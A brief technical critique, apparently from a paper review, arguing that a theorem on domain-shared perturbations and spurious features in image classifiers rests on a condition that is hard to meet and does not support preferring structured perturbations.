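The condition is very hard to meet. The theorem describes $\kappa$ as close to zero, and the proof takes $c_1$ to be positive. When $\kappa$ is small, $c_2$ is also positive and nearly equal to $c_1$, so the left side is positive and the condition fails. Substituting the formulas for the constants shows that the condition can hold only if $\delta$ cancels at least about 80% of the spurious feature. Because all images in the domain share the same $\delta$, a perturbation that cancels the feature for one label strengthens it for the other. Even where the condition holds, a lower bound that stops rising doesn't prove that the classifier relies less on the spurious feature. The theorem also applies to any perturbation shared across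 a domain, whatever its rank or spatial pattern, so it gives no reason to prefer structured perturbations to unstructured ones.
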